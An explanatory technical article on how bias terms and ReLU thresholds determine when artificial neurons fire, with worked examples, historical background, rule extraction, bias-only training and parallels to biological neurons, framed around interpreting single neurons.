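# How bias terms and ReLU thresholds decide when a neuron fires, and what that means for reading single neurons

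## What a ReLU neuron computes

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many simple arithmetic steps. For example, it might turn the pixels of a photograph into a score for each possible label. Much of this arithmetic takes place in small units called neurons, after the nerve cells that inspired them. Each neuron combines several numbers into one and passes the result to neurons further along. People who want to know how a network reaches its answers often start by asking what makes a single neuron respond, which depends partly on a number inside the neuron called its bias.

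Each neuron has one weight for every input, plus the bias. Training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts the network on many examples until its errors shrink, sets the weights and biases, and they normally stay put afterwards. For inputs x₁ to xₙ the neuron first computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

or, in shorthand, z = w·x + b. Here w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs, b is the bias, and z is the pre-activation. An activation function then turns z into the neuron's output, its activation. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the activation function max(0, z). It leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero.

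A ReLU neuron fires, meaning its activation is above zero, exactly when w·x is greater than −b, the neuron's threshold. A bias of −3 gives a threshold of +3, so a more negative bias makes the neuron harder to activate.

### One neuron by hand

Take a neuron with two inputs, a weight of 1 on each, and a bias of −1.5. Its threshold is 1.5. Three example points give these results:

| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Weighted sum | Pre-activation | Activation |
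|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The neuron outputs zero on the first point and fires on the other two. From the second point to the third, the weighted sum grows by half, from 2 to 3, but the activation triples because it equals only the amount by which the sum exceeds the threshold.

If the bias changes to −0.5 and the weights stay the same, the neuron fires on all three points, with activations of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. When the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the original neuron fires only if both inputs are on, and the new one fires if at least one is. Someone who looked only at the weights could not tell the two apart. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used the same threshold as the original neuron, 1.5, in *Learning Internal Representations* (1986) to make a unit turn on only when both of its inputs are on. Their unit was either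 on or off, while a ReLU neuron's activation also varies in strength.

### Where these neurons sit

In a convolutional network, a common design for images, each first-layer neuron takes its inputs from a small patch of pixels. The network applies the same weights and bias to every patch, so one neuron produces a grid of activations. If the weights are positive on the left half of the patch and negative on the right, the weighted sum is large where a bright area lies to the left of a dark one, and the bias determines how strong the contrast must be before the neuron fires. Neurons in later layers take in the activations of earlier ones. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, describe how edge detectors combine into curve detectors and later layers respond to things such as dogs and trucks.

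A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of numbers for each token through its layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers between them process each token separately. In an MLP layer, a first set of weights computes the pre-activations of the neurons, which often number in the thousands. The activation function acts on each pre-activation, then a second set of weights combines the activations, and the layer adds the result to the token's list. Many current language models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, and many have no bias in these layers. We start with ReLU because its threshold is exact.

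### From fixed thresholds to learned biases

Models of neurons had thresholds before they had bias terms. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) modelled a nerve cell as an all-or-none device that fires when a fixed number of its incoming connections are active at about the same time. To translate networks of these cells into statements of logic, they assumed that a network's structure never changes. They accepted that thresholds shift in living tissue, but argued that one can always substitute a fictitious network with constant thresholds whose behaviour is formally the same.

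In their main model, a single active inhibitory connection stops the neuron from firing. They also proved that networks with a milder rule, under which inhibition only raises the threshold, can compute the same things, apart from differences in timing. A negative weight in a modern network follows the milder rule, since subtracting 1 from the weighted sum has the same effect on firing as adding 1 to the threshold. *Artificial Neural Networks* (Mehlig, 2019) gives the textbook formula, which uses a weighted sum instead of a count of connections. The neuron outputs 1 if the sum minus the threshold is positive, and 0 if it is negative.

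In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) called the original perceptron a fixed-threshold model, whereas textbook versions usually learn their thresholds. A unit fired when the sum of its excitatory and inhibitory impulses reached the threshold, and learning changed only the unit's "value", roughly the strength of the impulses it sent out. Rosenblatt also worked out that raising the threshold lowers the share of units that a given stimulus activates.

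Two years later, Widrow and Hoff built Adaline, a machine with a threshold that training adjusted, and described it in *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (1960). Adaline sorted patterns that an operator set on a four-by-four array of switches. Each of the sixteen switches supplied +1 or −1, and the machine multiplied each signal by an adjustable weight and added the results. A seventeenth weight had its input fixed at +1, so it added a constant to the sum, and this constant set the threshold. After each pattern, the operator changed all seventeen weights, including the one that set the threshold, by the same amount, each in whichever direction reduced the error, until the error on that pattern was gone.

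*Connectionist Learning Procedures* (Hinton, 1989) gives a general method for replacing a threshold with a weight. A unit that computes w·x − θ, where θ is the threshold, can instead be given an extra input fixed at 1, with weight −θ. This weight is the bias, so b = −θ, and it "can be learned in just the same way as the other weights". This is why people who work with networks speak of biases where the older literature has thresholds.

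These early units mostly gave a yes or a no, or followed a smooth S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends. ReLU came into wide use from about 2010. In *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Nair and Hinton (2010) derived it by replacing one on-off unit with an endless series of copies that share the same weights but have increasingly negative biases. As a simplified example, suppose the copies have thresholds of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on. A weighted sum of 1 turns on one copy, a sum of 3 turns on three, and a negative sum turns on none. The number of active copies is therefore roughly max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum, and a single ReLU can compute that. Their own units were random, and the ReLU that approximates them includes noise. In their tests on recognising objects and verifying faces, the new units learned better features than on-off units did. Unlike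 on-off units, they also preserve relative intensities as signals pass through several layers.

Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, applied the rectifier to deep networks trained directly on labelled examples. At the time, such networks performed worse than ones first trained without labels, and the rectifier helped close the gap. In speech recognition, Zeiler, Ranzato and colleagues (2013), in *On Rectified Linear Units For Speech Processing*, found that replacing the S-shaped curve with the rectifier made training faster and simpler and improved results on new data.

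### Why people read neurons one at a time

The activations of a layer with a hundred neurons define a point in a hundred-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. Nothing so far gives a reason to study those axes rather than directions that combine many neurons.

In a purely linear layer, there is no reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one can apply any invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation, to the layer's output and undo it in the weights that follow. The network still computes the same function, but each neuron now stands for something else.

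ReLU prevents this because it acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons have pre-activations (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). But if we rotate the pair by 45 degrees first, (1, −1) becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Swapping the two neurons before ReLU and swapping them back afterwards still gives (1, 0). So does multiplying one of them by 3 before ReLU and dividing it by 3 afterwards, since max(0, 3z) = 3 × max(0, z). In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) proved that an invertible linear map applied before ReLU has an equivalent linear map after it only if the map reorders the neurons, rescales them by positive factors, or does both.

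They tested this on a five-layer image classifier. They scrambled one layer's weights and biases, either by reordering and rescaling them or by applying a random rotation. They then froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. The later layers recovered far better after reordering and rescaling than after rotation.

None of this shows that the axes mean anything to a human reader. Godfrey and colleagues tested how many neurons in an image network match a concept people would recognise, and whether rotating the axes lowers that number. Earlier work had found that individual neurons match human concepts better than random mixtures of neurons do. In networks with no activation function at the point of measurement, the mixtures did just as well. One of these networks was a modified version of the ReLU network it was compared with, so the difference is hard to attribute to the general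 design. Godfrey and colleagues still acknowledge that their case for reading single neurons is speculative, and they note older evidence that many directions mixing several neurons look meaningful too.

Another of its experiments suggests that the alignment is only partial. If two networks learned the same features and gave each feature its own neuron, reordering and rescaling the first network's activations would convert them into the second's. Godfrey and colleagues joined the front half of one trained network to the back half of another through a connection that could only reorder and rescale activations. At most layers the loss of accuracy was under about 10%, which is surprisingly small, but an unrestricted linear connection did clearly better.

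### Features, and neurons that answer to several

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this is a curve" or "this word is plural". A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature. The curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image network, are the standard example. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several features that have no apparent connection. Klindt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a neuron that fires for both cars and cats.

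These terms are less precise than they seem. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and did not commit to any. Hinton noted the underlying difficulty in 1989, which is that whether one unit stands for one thing depends on the vocabulary of the person describing it, and one can always invent a vocabulary in which it does. A neuron that looks polysemantic may respond to a single property that the observer has no word for.

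In superposition, a network as a whole represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that overlap slightly. In the simplest demonstration by Elhage and colleagues, a small network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. It kept only the two most important features when the features were present most of the time, but kept more than two when each feature was rare. Keeping more than two caused interference, the unwanted signal that one feature produces in a unit meant for another. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove some of this interference.

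Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, would explain polysemanticity, because some neurons would have to respond to more than one feature. Polysemanticity is something researchers observe in neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation for it, though people often use the words interchangeably. Suppose one neuron's activation is A + B and another's is A, where A and B are the only features. The first neuron is polysemantic without superposition, since there are only as many features as neurons, and subtracting the second activation from the first recovers B exactly. Superposition is still a concern, and Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider a version of it that affects the weights to be a central obstacle to moving from explanations of single examples to a general account of a model.

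### The network's threshold and the observer's cut-off

To decide what a neuron responds to, an observer has to choose a cut-off, which is the activation above which they count the neuron as active. The cut-off is easy to confuse with the threshold, but the threshold is part of the network and applies to the weighted sum rather than the activation.

The neuron from the table shows how a neuron's threshold can be confused with an observer's cut-off. Its threshold is 1.5, and it fires on (1, 1) and (2, 1). An observer who sets the cut-off at 1 counts only (2, 1), where the activation is 1.5. An activation above 1 requires a weighted sum above 2.5, so if the observer records only "active" or "inactive", this neuron looks the same as one with a bias of −2.5. The rest of the network still receives 0.5 from the neuron on (1, 1).

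Often the cut-off is implicit. Klindt and colleagues score a neuron by how similar the five images that activate it most strongly are to one another. The experiments with human judges they modeled this on showed people the top nine. Either choice amounts to a cut-off just below the activation of the weakest image on the list. That level varies from neuron to neuron and is usually far above zero. A neuron whose top five images all show cats may also fire, more weakly, on thousands of other images.

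## How the bias places the firing boundary

A ReLU neuron divides inputs into those that make it fire and those that do not. The boundary is the set of points where w·x = −b. With two inputs it is a straight line, with three it is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space.

### Direction and distance

The weights can be drawn as an arrow w that starts at the origin, the point where every input is zero. The boundary is perpendicular to this arrow. For any two points p and q on the boundary, w·p and w·q both equal −b, so w·(p − q) = 0 and the line joining p and q is at a right angle to w.

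To find how far away the boundary is, start at the origin and move in the direction of w. After a distance t, the weighted sum is t‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the arrow (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The sum reaches −b when

t = −b/‖w‖

Take w = (3, 4) and b = −10. The arrow has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the boundary lies 10/5 = 2 from the origin. Its nearest point is (1.2, 1.6), where 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10. Keeping the weights and changing only the bias gives:

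| Bias | Signed distance from origin | Where the boundary crosses the x₂ axis | Fires on (1, 1)? | Fires on (0, 0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 3 | 3.75 | no | no |
| −10 | 2 | 2.5 | no | no |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| 5 | −1 | −1.25 | yes | yes |

The four boundaries are parallel. Mehlig writes the two-input boundary as x₂ = −(w₁/w₂)x₁ + θ/w₂, where θ is the threshold. The slope depends only on the weights, so changing the bias slides the boundary along w without turning it. If the distance is negative, the boundary lies on the opposite side of the origin from w, and the neuron fires even when every input is zero.

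With a bias of zero, whether the neuron fires depends only on the input's direction, because doubling the input doubles the weighted sum without changing its sign. With a bias of −10, firing also depends on the input's size. The input (1, 1) gives a weighted sum of 7 and does not activate the neuron, while (2, 2), which points in the same direction, gives 14 and does. No input with length less than 2 can activate this neuron. If the inputs are pixel values, a faint version of a pattern may fail to activate a neuron that a stronger version activates.

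We can also hold the inputs fixed and vary the bias. The neuron with weights (3, 4) fires on (1, 1) when b is above −7, on (2, 1) when b is above −10, and on (2, 2) when b is above −14. A thousand inputs give at most a thousand such values of b. Changing the bias between two neighbouring values does not change which inputs activate the neuron, but it does change how strongly they activate it.

Each neuron in a layer has one boundary, and together the boundaries cut the input space into regions. *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (Chaudhari and Moura, 2026) labels each region with an activation code, a list of ones and zeros that records which neurons fire there. If the codes of two inputs differ in five places, a straight line between the inputs crosses five boundaries.

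### Why raw biases cannot be compared

Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged. The firing boundary also stays in place, because −b/‖w‖ is the same. For example, a neuron with weights (3, 4), a bias of −10 and an outgoing weight of 1 is equivalent to one with weights (0.6, 0.8), a bias of −2 and an outgoing weight of 5. On the input (2, 2), the first has an activation of 4 and the second has 0.8, but both pass on 4. Ranking neurons by bias, with the most negative taken as the most selective, would therefore rank them partly by an arbitrary scale.

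In *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases*, Macià and Nakamura (2026) remove the incoming weight from neurons in single-input networks. When w is positive, wx + b equals w(x + b/w), and the factor w can move into the outgoing weight. This leaves max(0, x + b/w), which is determined entirely by −b/w, the point where the neuron starts to fire. The same principle applies to negative weights, but the network then needs an extra straight-line term.

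Dividing by ‖w‖ removes the arbitrary scale but does not show how selective a neuron is, because that depends on the data. Suppose the inputs centre on the origin and the boundary is 2 units away. If the inputs typically vary by about 1 in the direction of w, few reach the boundary, but if they vary by about 100, almost half lie beyond it.

### Biases hidden in the inputs

The inputs often do not centre on the origin, and their average then acts as a second bias. If μ is the average input, the pre-activation is

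w·x + b = w·(x − μ) + (b + w·μ)

If μ is the average input, a neuron's pre-activation w·x + b equals w·(x − μ) + (b + w·μ). The first term varies around zero, and the constant b + w·μ acts as the effective bias. For example, if a neuron has weights (3, 4) and a bias of −10, and the average input is (2, 1), then w·μ = 10 and the effective bias is 0. The boundary passes through the average input, so the neuron may fire on about half of the data even though its bias looks strongly negative.

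This matters in most layers after the first. ReLU activations are never negative, so any neuron that sometimes fires has a positive average activation. A neuron in the next layer with mostly negative weights can therefore be hard to activate even if its bias is zero.

Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, point out that neuroscientists usually model steady signals from other brain areas as biases. They also see a parallel in transformers, where a fixed passage at the start of the input can change the output while the weights stay the same.

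Normalisation layers are another source of hidden biases. Batch normalisation, or BatchNorm, subtracts a quantity's average over a batch of examples and divides by its spread (the standard deviation). It then multiplies the result by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. Suppose a network applies BatchNorm to a neuron's pre-activation just before ReLU. Subtracting the average removes b completely, because b is the same for every example. The neuron now fires when

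γ(w·x − m)/s + β > 0

where m and s are the average and spread of w·x. For positive γ, this puts the threshold at m − sβ/γ. If m = 4, s = 2, γ = 1 and β = −1, the neuron fires when w·x is above 6, whatever the value of b.

Layer normalisation (LayerNorm), common in transformers, standardises the numbers within each token's list instead of across examples. When it comes just before an MLP layer, its shift β adds the constant w·β to each neuron's weighted sum, for a total bias of b + w·β. An MLP layer with no bias terms can therefore still have biases in effect. If LayerNorm's scale is 1 and its shift is 0, a list of 100 numbers always comes out as a vector of length 10, so a neuron with a negative bias can never fire if its boundary lies more than 10 from the origin.

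### From the bias to the firing rate

The firing rate, the share of inputs on which a neuron fires, takes both the scale of the weights and the spread of the data into account. If the weighted sum follows a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, across the inputs, there is a simple formula for it. Let m be the mean of the weighted sum and s its spread. The neuron fires when w·x > −b, which is the same as

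(w·x − m)/s > −(m + b)/s

The left side follows a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and spread 1. Because the curve is symmetric, the share of it above −t equals the share below t, written Φ(t). Hence

firing rate = Φ((m + b)/s)

With m = 0 and s = 1, a bias of 0 gives a firing rate of 50%, and biases of −1, −2 and −3 give about 16%, 2.3% and 0.13%. Lowering the bias from −1 to −2 makes firing about 7 times rarer, and lowering it from −2 to −3 makes it about 17 times rarer. The same change in bias therefore has a larger proportional effect on the firing rate of a neuron that already fires rarely.

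If the neuron with weights (3, 4) and a bias of −10 receives two independent inputs, each following a standard normal distribution, its weighted sum has mean 0 and standard deviation 5. Its firing rate is then Φ(−10/5) = Φ(−2), or 2.3%, where the 2 is the boundary's distance from the origin. If the average input moves to (2, 1), the rate rises to Φ(0), or 50%. For a neuron with BatchNorm before its ReLU and a positive scale, the formula reduces to Φ(β/γ).

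Given data, one can set the threshold at a percentile of the weighted sums without using the formula. A threshold at the 90th percentile gives a firing rate of 10%, whatever the shape of the distribution. Liang and Xu (2020), in *Univariate ReLU neural network and its application in nonlinear system identification*, suggested such quantiles as one way to set biases directly from the data instead of training them.

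### When the bell curve is wrong

A sum of many small, roughly independent contributions tends towards a bell curve, which makes the Gaussian assumption reasonable for some neurons. Most theorems about wide networks don't guarantee it, because a firing rate describes one neuron with fixed weights across many inputs, and these theorems concern a different kind of randomness. *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for example, deals with networks whose weights and biases are random, and whose outputs approach a Gaussian process as the layers widen. The input stays fixed while the weights vary from one random network to another.

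The fraction of neurons that fire on a given input can differ widely from the fraction of inputs on which a given neuron fires. In Chaudhari and Moura's untrained networks, any given input activates half of the neurons on average, but a neuron whose initial bias is very negative may fire on almost no inputs.

The assumption fails badly when a neuron responds strongly to something rare. Suppose a feature is present in 1% of inputs and adds 10 to the weighted sum, while everything else contributes bell-shaped noise with mean 0 and spread 1. The weighted sum then has mean 0.1 and spread 1.41. Most values lie near zero, but there is a small second group around 10, far out in what statisticians call a heavy tail. The formula gives poor estimates:

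| Bias | Firing rate from the formula | Actual firing rate | Share of firings with the feature present |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 26% | 17% | 6% |
| −2 | 8.9% | 3.3% | 31% |
| −3 | 2.0% | 1.1% | 88% |
| −5 | 0.03% | 1.0% | nearly 100% |

At a bias of −5, the formula gives a firing rate about 40 times too low because it spreads the rare large values over a smooth curve, but they actually cluster well above the threshold. The actual rate hardly changes between −3 and −5 because noise rarely activates the neuron in that range, while the feature still does nearly every time.

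The last column matters most for reading the neuron. The neuron's weights are the same in all four rows, but at a bias of −1 most of its firings are noise, and at −5 almost every firing indicates the feature. A neuron that fires only on the extremes of a plain bell curve can also have a low firing rate, so it helps to plot the distribution of the weighted sums before interpreting the rate.

### How the bias sets the logical rule

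With two on-off inputs, as we saw, the bias decides whether a neuron needs both or only one. With three such inputs, each with a weight of 1, it can also require at least two of the three:

| Bias | Fires when | Firing rate if each input is on 10% of the time, independently |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | any input is on | 27% |
| −1.5 | at least two are on | 2.8% |
| −2.5 | all three are on | 0.1% |

If the inputs stand for whiskers, fur and pointed ears, the first neuron fires on a fur coat, while the third fires only on something much more like a cat. A rule that requires at least M of N conditions is called an M-of-N rule. "Any" means M = 1, and "all" means M = N. A condition can also be that an input is off. For example, a neuron with weights of 1 and −1 and a bias of −0.5 fires only if its first input is on and its second is off.

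A single neuron cannot follow some firing rules, whatever its weights and bias. For example, it cannot fire when exactly one of two inputs is on and not fire otherwise, because no straight line separates (1, 0) and (0, 1) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). Mehlig notes that a single threshold unit can compute all of the 16 possible logical functions of two inputs except this one and its opposite.

### Reading trained neurons as rules

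In the early 1990s, several researchers tried to turn trained networks back into written rules. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) started from rules that biologists had written for recognising certain stretches of DNA. They built a network whose units stood for the conditions and conclusions in those rules, trained it on examples, and extracted a revised set of rules. They assumed that every unit is nearly fully on or fully off, which holds if its S-shaped activation function is steep enough. They subtracted the bias from the weighted sum instead of adding it, so their bias equals the threshold, −b.

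The existing method searched for every combination of inputs whose weights add up to more than the threshold, and wrote one rule for each. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a simple pattern can be hard to see in the resulting list. In one example, four rules were together equivalent to "at least three of B, C, D and not-E".

Towell and Shavlik's method, MofN, looks for such patterns directly. It sorts a unit's incoming weights into groups of similar size and replaces each weight with its group's average. It then drops any group that can never affect whether the unit turns on, or that makes no difference on the training examples. These changes can alter when the unit turns on, so the method holds the weights fixed and retrains the biases. Finally, it writes each unit as a rule and simplifies the rule where possible.

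One of their examples had four inputs with an average weight of 1.1 and three with an average weight of 6.1. Suppose the threshold is 11. Two large weights add up to 12.2, which is enough, while one large weight and all four small ones add up to only 10.5. The small inputs therefore never matter, and the neuron fires when at least two of the three large inputs are active. If the threshold were 10, one large input and all four small ones would be enough, so the small inputs would sometimes matter. Which inputs one can safely ignore therefore depends on the bias.

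Unequal weights can produce more complicated rules. In another of their examples, four inputs have a weight of 5.1, three have a weight of 3.5, and the threshold is 10. The unit turns on if at least two of the first group are on, if one of the first group and two of the second are on, or if all three of the second group are on.

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two DNA tasks, recognising promoters (sequences that start the expression of a gene) and finding the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep and the parts they cut out. On the training examples, the extracted rules gave the same answer as the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for boundaries. On new examples, the rules were about as accurate as the networks. For promoters, nine rules replaced a network with about 3,000 connections.

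The biologists' promoter rules required an exact match at every listed position and rejected all 106 examples, half of which were promoters. Many of the extracted rules accepted a partial match, much as lowering a threshold changes "all three" to "at least two".

Despite the high agreement, when the network gave a wrong answer on a training example, the rules gave the same wrong answer only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for the boundaries. That may be welcome in a tool for classifying DNA, and Towell and Shavlik suggest that extraction removes some of the network's overfitting, meaning its reliance on accidents of the training data. But it is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know why a network makes mistakes.

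The method also depends on inputs that already have meanings. "At least two of B, C and D" explains a unit only if someone knows what B, C and D are. In these networks the first inputs were DNA letters at known positions, and the later units took their names from the biologists' rules. Towell and Shavlik had to assume that training left those meanings mostly intact. They found that it usually did, but they listed large shifts in meaning as a problem and said the method needed a network that was comprehensible from the start. Saito and Nakano had earlier extracted rules from a network without such labels. They had to link the inputs directly to the outputs, and got more than 400 rules for one of the 23 outputs.

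Rule extraction is also harder when inputs are continuous. According to the review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), most methods expect binary or categorical inputs. Continuous inputs usually have to be divided into categories first, which means choosing a cut-off for each one.

In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) used cut-offs to treat neurons as on or off so that they could apply M-of-N rules to deep image networks. For each neuron they wanted to explain, they chose the cut-off that revealed the most about the network's final answer, then chose the cut-offs for its inputs that best predicted whether the neuron was active. In the inner layers, they often found no rule that was both simple and accurate. In the final layer, rules that used as few as 3 of 128 units were often over 99% accurate.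 They concluded that rule extraction might be impossible as a general way to explain a network but could still explain parts of one. Their result doesn't show how much of the failure came from reducing graded activations to on and off, and how much came from neurons that combine many inputs with very different weights.

Logic can, in principle, describe networks of on-off neurons exactly. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that logic circuits can be translated efficiently into networks of on-off neurons with weights and biases of −1, 0 or 1, and back again. But an exact translation of a large network is a large circuit, which may be no easier to understand.

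### What biases alone can represent

A network can approximate a wide range of functions by moving its boundaries without turning them. Williams and colleagues recently studied networks with one hidden layer, the layer between input and output, in which all the weights are random and fixed and training changes only the hidden neurons' biases. They proved that if the layer is wide enough, such a network can almost certainly approximate any continuous function as closely as desired over a bounded region of inputs.

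The proof uses biases to turn neurons off. An ordinary network with suitable weights and biases can approximate the function. A large enough random layer will almost certainly contain a close match for the weights of each neuron in that network. The proof gives the matching neurons the biases they need and gives all the others biases so negative that they never fire on any input in the region. It requires enormous layer widths, and Williams and colleagues treat it as showing only that a solution exists.

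Their experiments needed far fewer neurons. They gave a network 32,000 hidden neurons with random weights and trained a separate set of biases for each of seven tasks, including recognising handwritten digits, clothing and characters from several scripts. Its accuracy was close to that of a fully trained network of the same size on every task except recognising a set of Japanese characters, where it was significantly worse. Each task required training only 32,000 biases, compared with about 25 million parameters in the fully trained network. The weights were random and identical across tasks, so nobody could have told from them which task the network was performing.

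Training used the biases for more than switching neurons on or off. On handwritten digits, Williams and colleagues compared bias training with a method that could only keep or remove each neuron. With the same random weights, bias training reached 93.4% accuracy and the keep-or-remove method reached 91.9%. The two methods also kept partly different sets of neurons, although Williams and colleagues caution that different training schedules may have contributed to this.

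Chaudhari and Moura show that as long as the same neurons fire, changing the biases only adds a constant to the output. Each firing neuron contributes its outgoing weight times the change in its bias, and silent neurons contribute nothing. Within a region where the activation code stays the same, the biases can therefore raise or lower the output but cannot change its slope. A bias change shifts the outputs for two inputs with the same code by the same amount, however far apart the inputs are. It can shift them by different amounts only if it moves a firing boundary between them.

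In their experiments, wide networks needed little of this. For a typical input, training changed whether a neuron fired for 12.5% of neurons in a network with 256 hidden neurons, but only 1.4% in one with 16,384. The wider network also fitted the training data far more closely. The proof by Williams and colleagues, by contrast, switches off nearly every neuron. The experiment used just 30 training examples with five inputs each, so it provides little evidence about how biases behave in large trained models.

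Macià and Nakamura consider the opposite case, in which the biases are fixed and the outgoing weights are trained. In a network with one input, each ReLU neuron adds a bend to the output at the point where it starts to fire. If the bends are evenly spaced, the network plus a straight line can represent any continuous curve made of straight pieces that join at those bends. The change in slope at each bend determines that neuron's outgoing weight. For example, 2x − 4 max(0, x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1.

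Macià and Nakamura also report that in small networks with trainable biases, the learned values spread roughly evenly over the relevant range, and they suggest that one could often fix the biases in advance without losing much. This suggestion is easiest to justify with a single input, where each boundary is a point on a line. With more inputs, each boundary also has a direction, and evenly spaced biases do not help if the weights point the wrong way.

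## What the ReLU passes on and what it discards

A ReLU neuron outputs zero for every input below its firing boundary, so pre-activations of −0.1 and −100 have the same effect on later layers. Above the boundary, the ReLU preserves differences between weighted sums. If one input's weighted sum is 0.8 larger than another's, its activation is also 0.8 larger. But a negative bias lowers all these activations by the same amount, which changes the ratios between them.

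Information that one neuron discards may still reach later layers by another route. A second neuron with the opposite weights and bias computes max(0, −z), which is positive exactly when the first neuron's pre-activation z is negative. Subtracting the second neuron's activation from the first's gives back z. In a transformer, an MLP layer also adds its output to the token's list of numbers instead of replacing it, so later layers still receive the neurons' inputs.

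### Cats, cars and dogs

Suppose a neuron in an image network has a weighted sum of 3.0 for a typical photo of a cat, 2.2 for a car and 1.8 for a dog. Its activations depend on the bias:

| Bias | Cat (3.0) | Car (2.2) | Dog (1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| −2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| −2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The weights are the same in all three rows. With a bias of −1, the neuron looks polysemantic. At −2 it looks like a cat detector with a weak response to cars, and at −2.5 it fires only for cats.

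If something else in a car photo, such as a furry seat cover, adds 0.5 to the weighted sum, the sum is 2.7 and the neuron fires with an activation of 0.2, even with a bias of −2.5. Interference from other features could have the same effect. The neuron was already sensitive to cars, but the sum for a plain car was 0.3 below the threshold. A dog photo would need more than 0.7 of extra signal to make it fire. If every photo had the extra 0.5, the activations would match the row for a bias of −2, because adding a constant to the weighted sum has the same effect as raising the bias by the same amount.

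Someone who looks only at the photos that activate this neuron may never notice that cars also raise its weighted sum. Recording the weighted sum instead of the activation would reveal this, and so would testing the neuron on photos that combine a car with other things. If no car photo in the data has enough extra signal to make the neuron fire, the neuron works as a cat detector in practice.

The more selective neuron also passes on a weaker signal, 0.5 for a cat instead of 2.0. To have the same effect on the next layer, its outgoing weight would have to be four times as large, and the car with the seat cover would then have as much effect as an activation of 0.8 in the less selective neuron. The activations also exaggerate relative differences between cats. A cat with a weighted sum of 3.3, 10% above the typical cat's, has an activation of 0.8, 60% above the typical cat's.

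### The iceberg effect in visual cortex

Neuroscientists call a similar pattern the iceberg effect. A nerve cell sends out electrical spikes only when the voltage across its membrane rises past a threshold, so a recording of the spikes misses voltage changes that stay below the threshold.

In *Membrane Potential and Firing Rate in Cat Primary Visual Cortex*, Carandini and Ferster (2000) recorded voltage and spikes at the same time from inside cells in the visual cortex of cats. The cats were shown striped patterns drifting across a screen at twelve angles. On average, across 28 cells with a clear preference for one orientation, the voltage response fell to half its peak 38 degrees from the preferred angle, while the spike response did so at only 23 degrees. Stripes at some of the angles in between raised the voltage without producing many spikes.

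Carandini and Ferster found that a simple model accounted for the sharper tuning. In the model, the firing rate is zero below about −54 millivolts and rises by about 7 spikes per second for each millivolt above that, which is a ReLU with a slope. The model predicted the firing rates well, but not the timing of individual spikes.

Experiments on biological neurons show two ways that spikes can become less selective. *Asymmetric retinal direction tuning predicts optokinetic eye movements across stimulus conditions* describes retinal cells that prefer one direction of motion. Extra excitation with no preferred direction pushes their voltage past the threshold for more directions. *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* reports that restricting food made spike tuning 32% broader in the visual cortex of mice. The tuning of the voltage below threshold stayed the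 same, but the voltage varied more.

Real cells can also sharpen their tuning in ways a threshold does not explain. In *Laminar-specific control of response gain and orientation-tuning by parvalbumin-expressing inhibitory interneurons*, Vafaei, Clark and colleagues (2026) switched a type of inhibitory cell on or off in the visual cortex of marmosets. In 54% of the 495 cells they analysed, the effect did not fit a ReLU-like model. In these cells, switching the inhibitory cells on sharpened tuning by more than the iceberg effect predicts. In a ReLU neuron, by contrast, the threshold accounts for the whole difference between the weighted sum and the activation.

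### The conflict in a single bias

The bias that silenced the cat neuron on cars and dogs also cut its response to cats from 3.0 to 0.5. This is a particular problem when the size of the activation has to be right, as in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on a model's activations. The SAE's encoder turns those activations into a few active units from a large dictionary. Its decoder rebuilds the original activations by adding up one direction per active unit, each multiplied by that unit's activation. If a unit's activation is too small, so is its part of the reconstruction.

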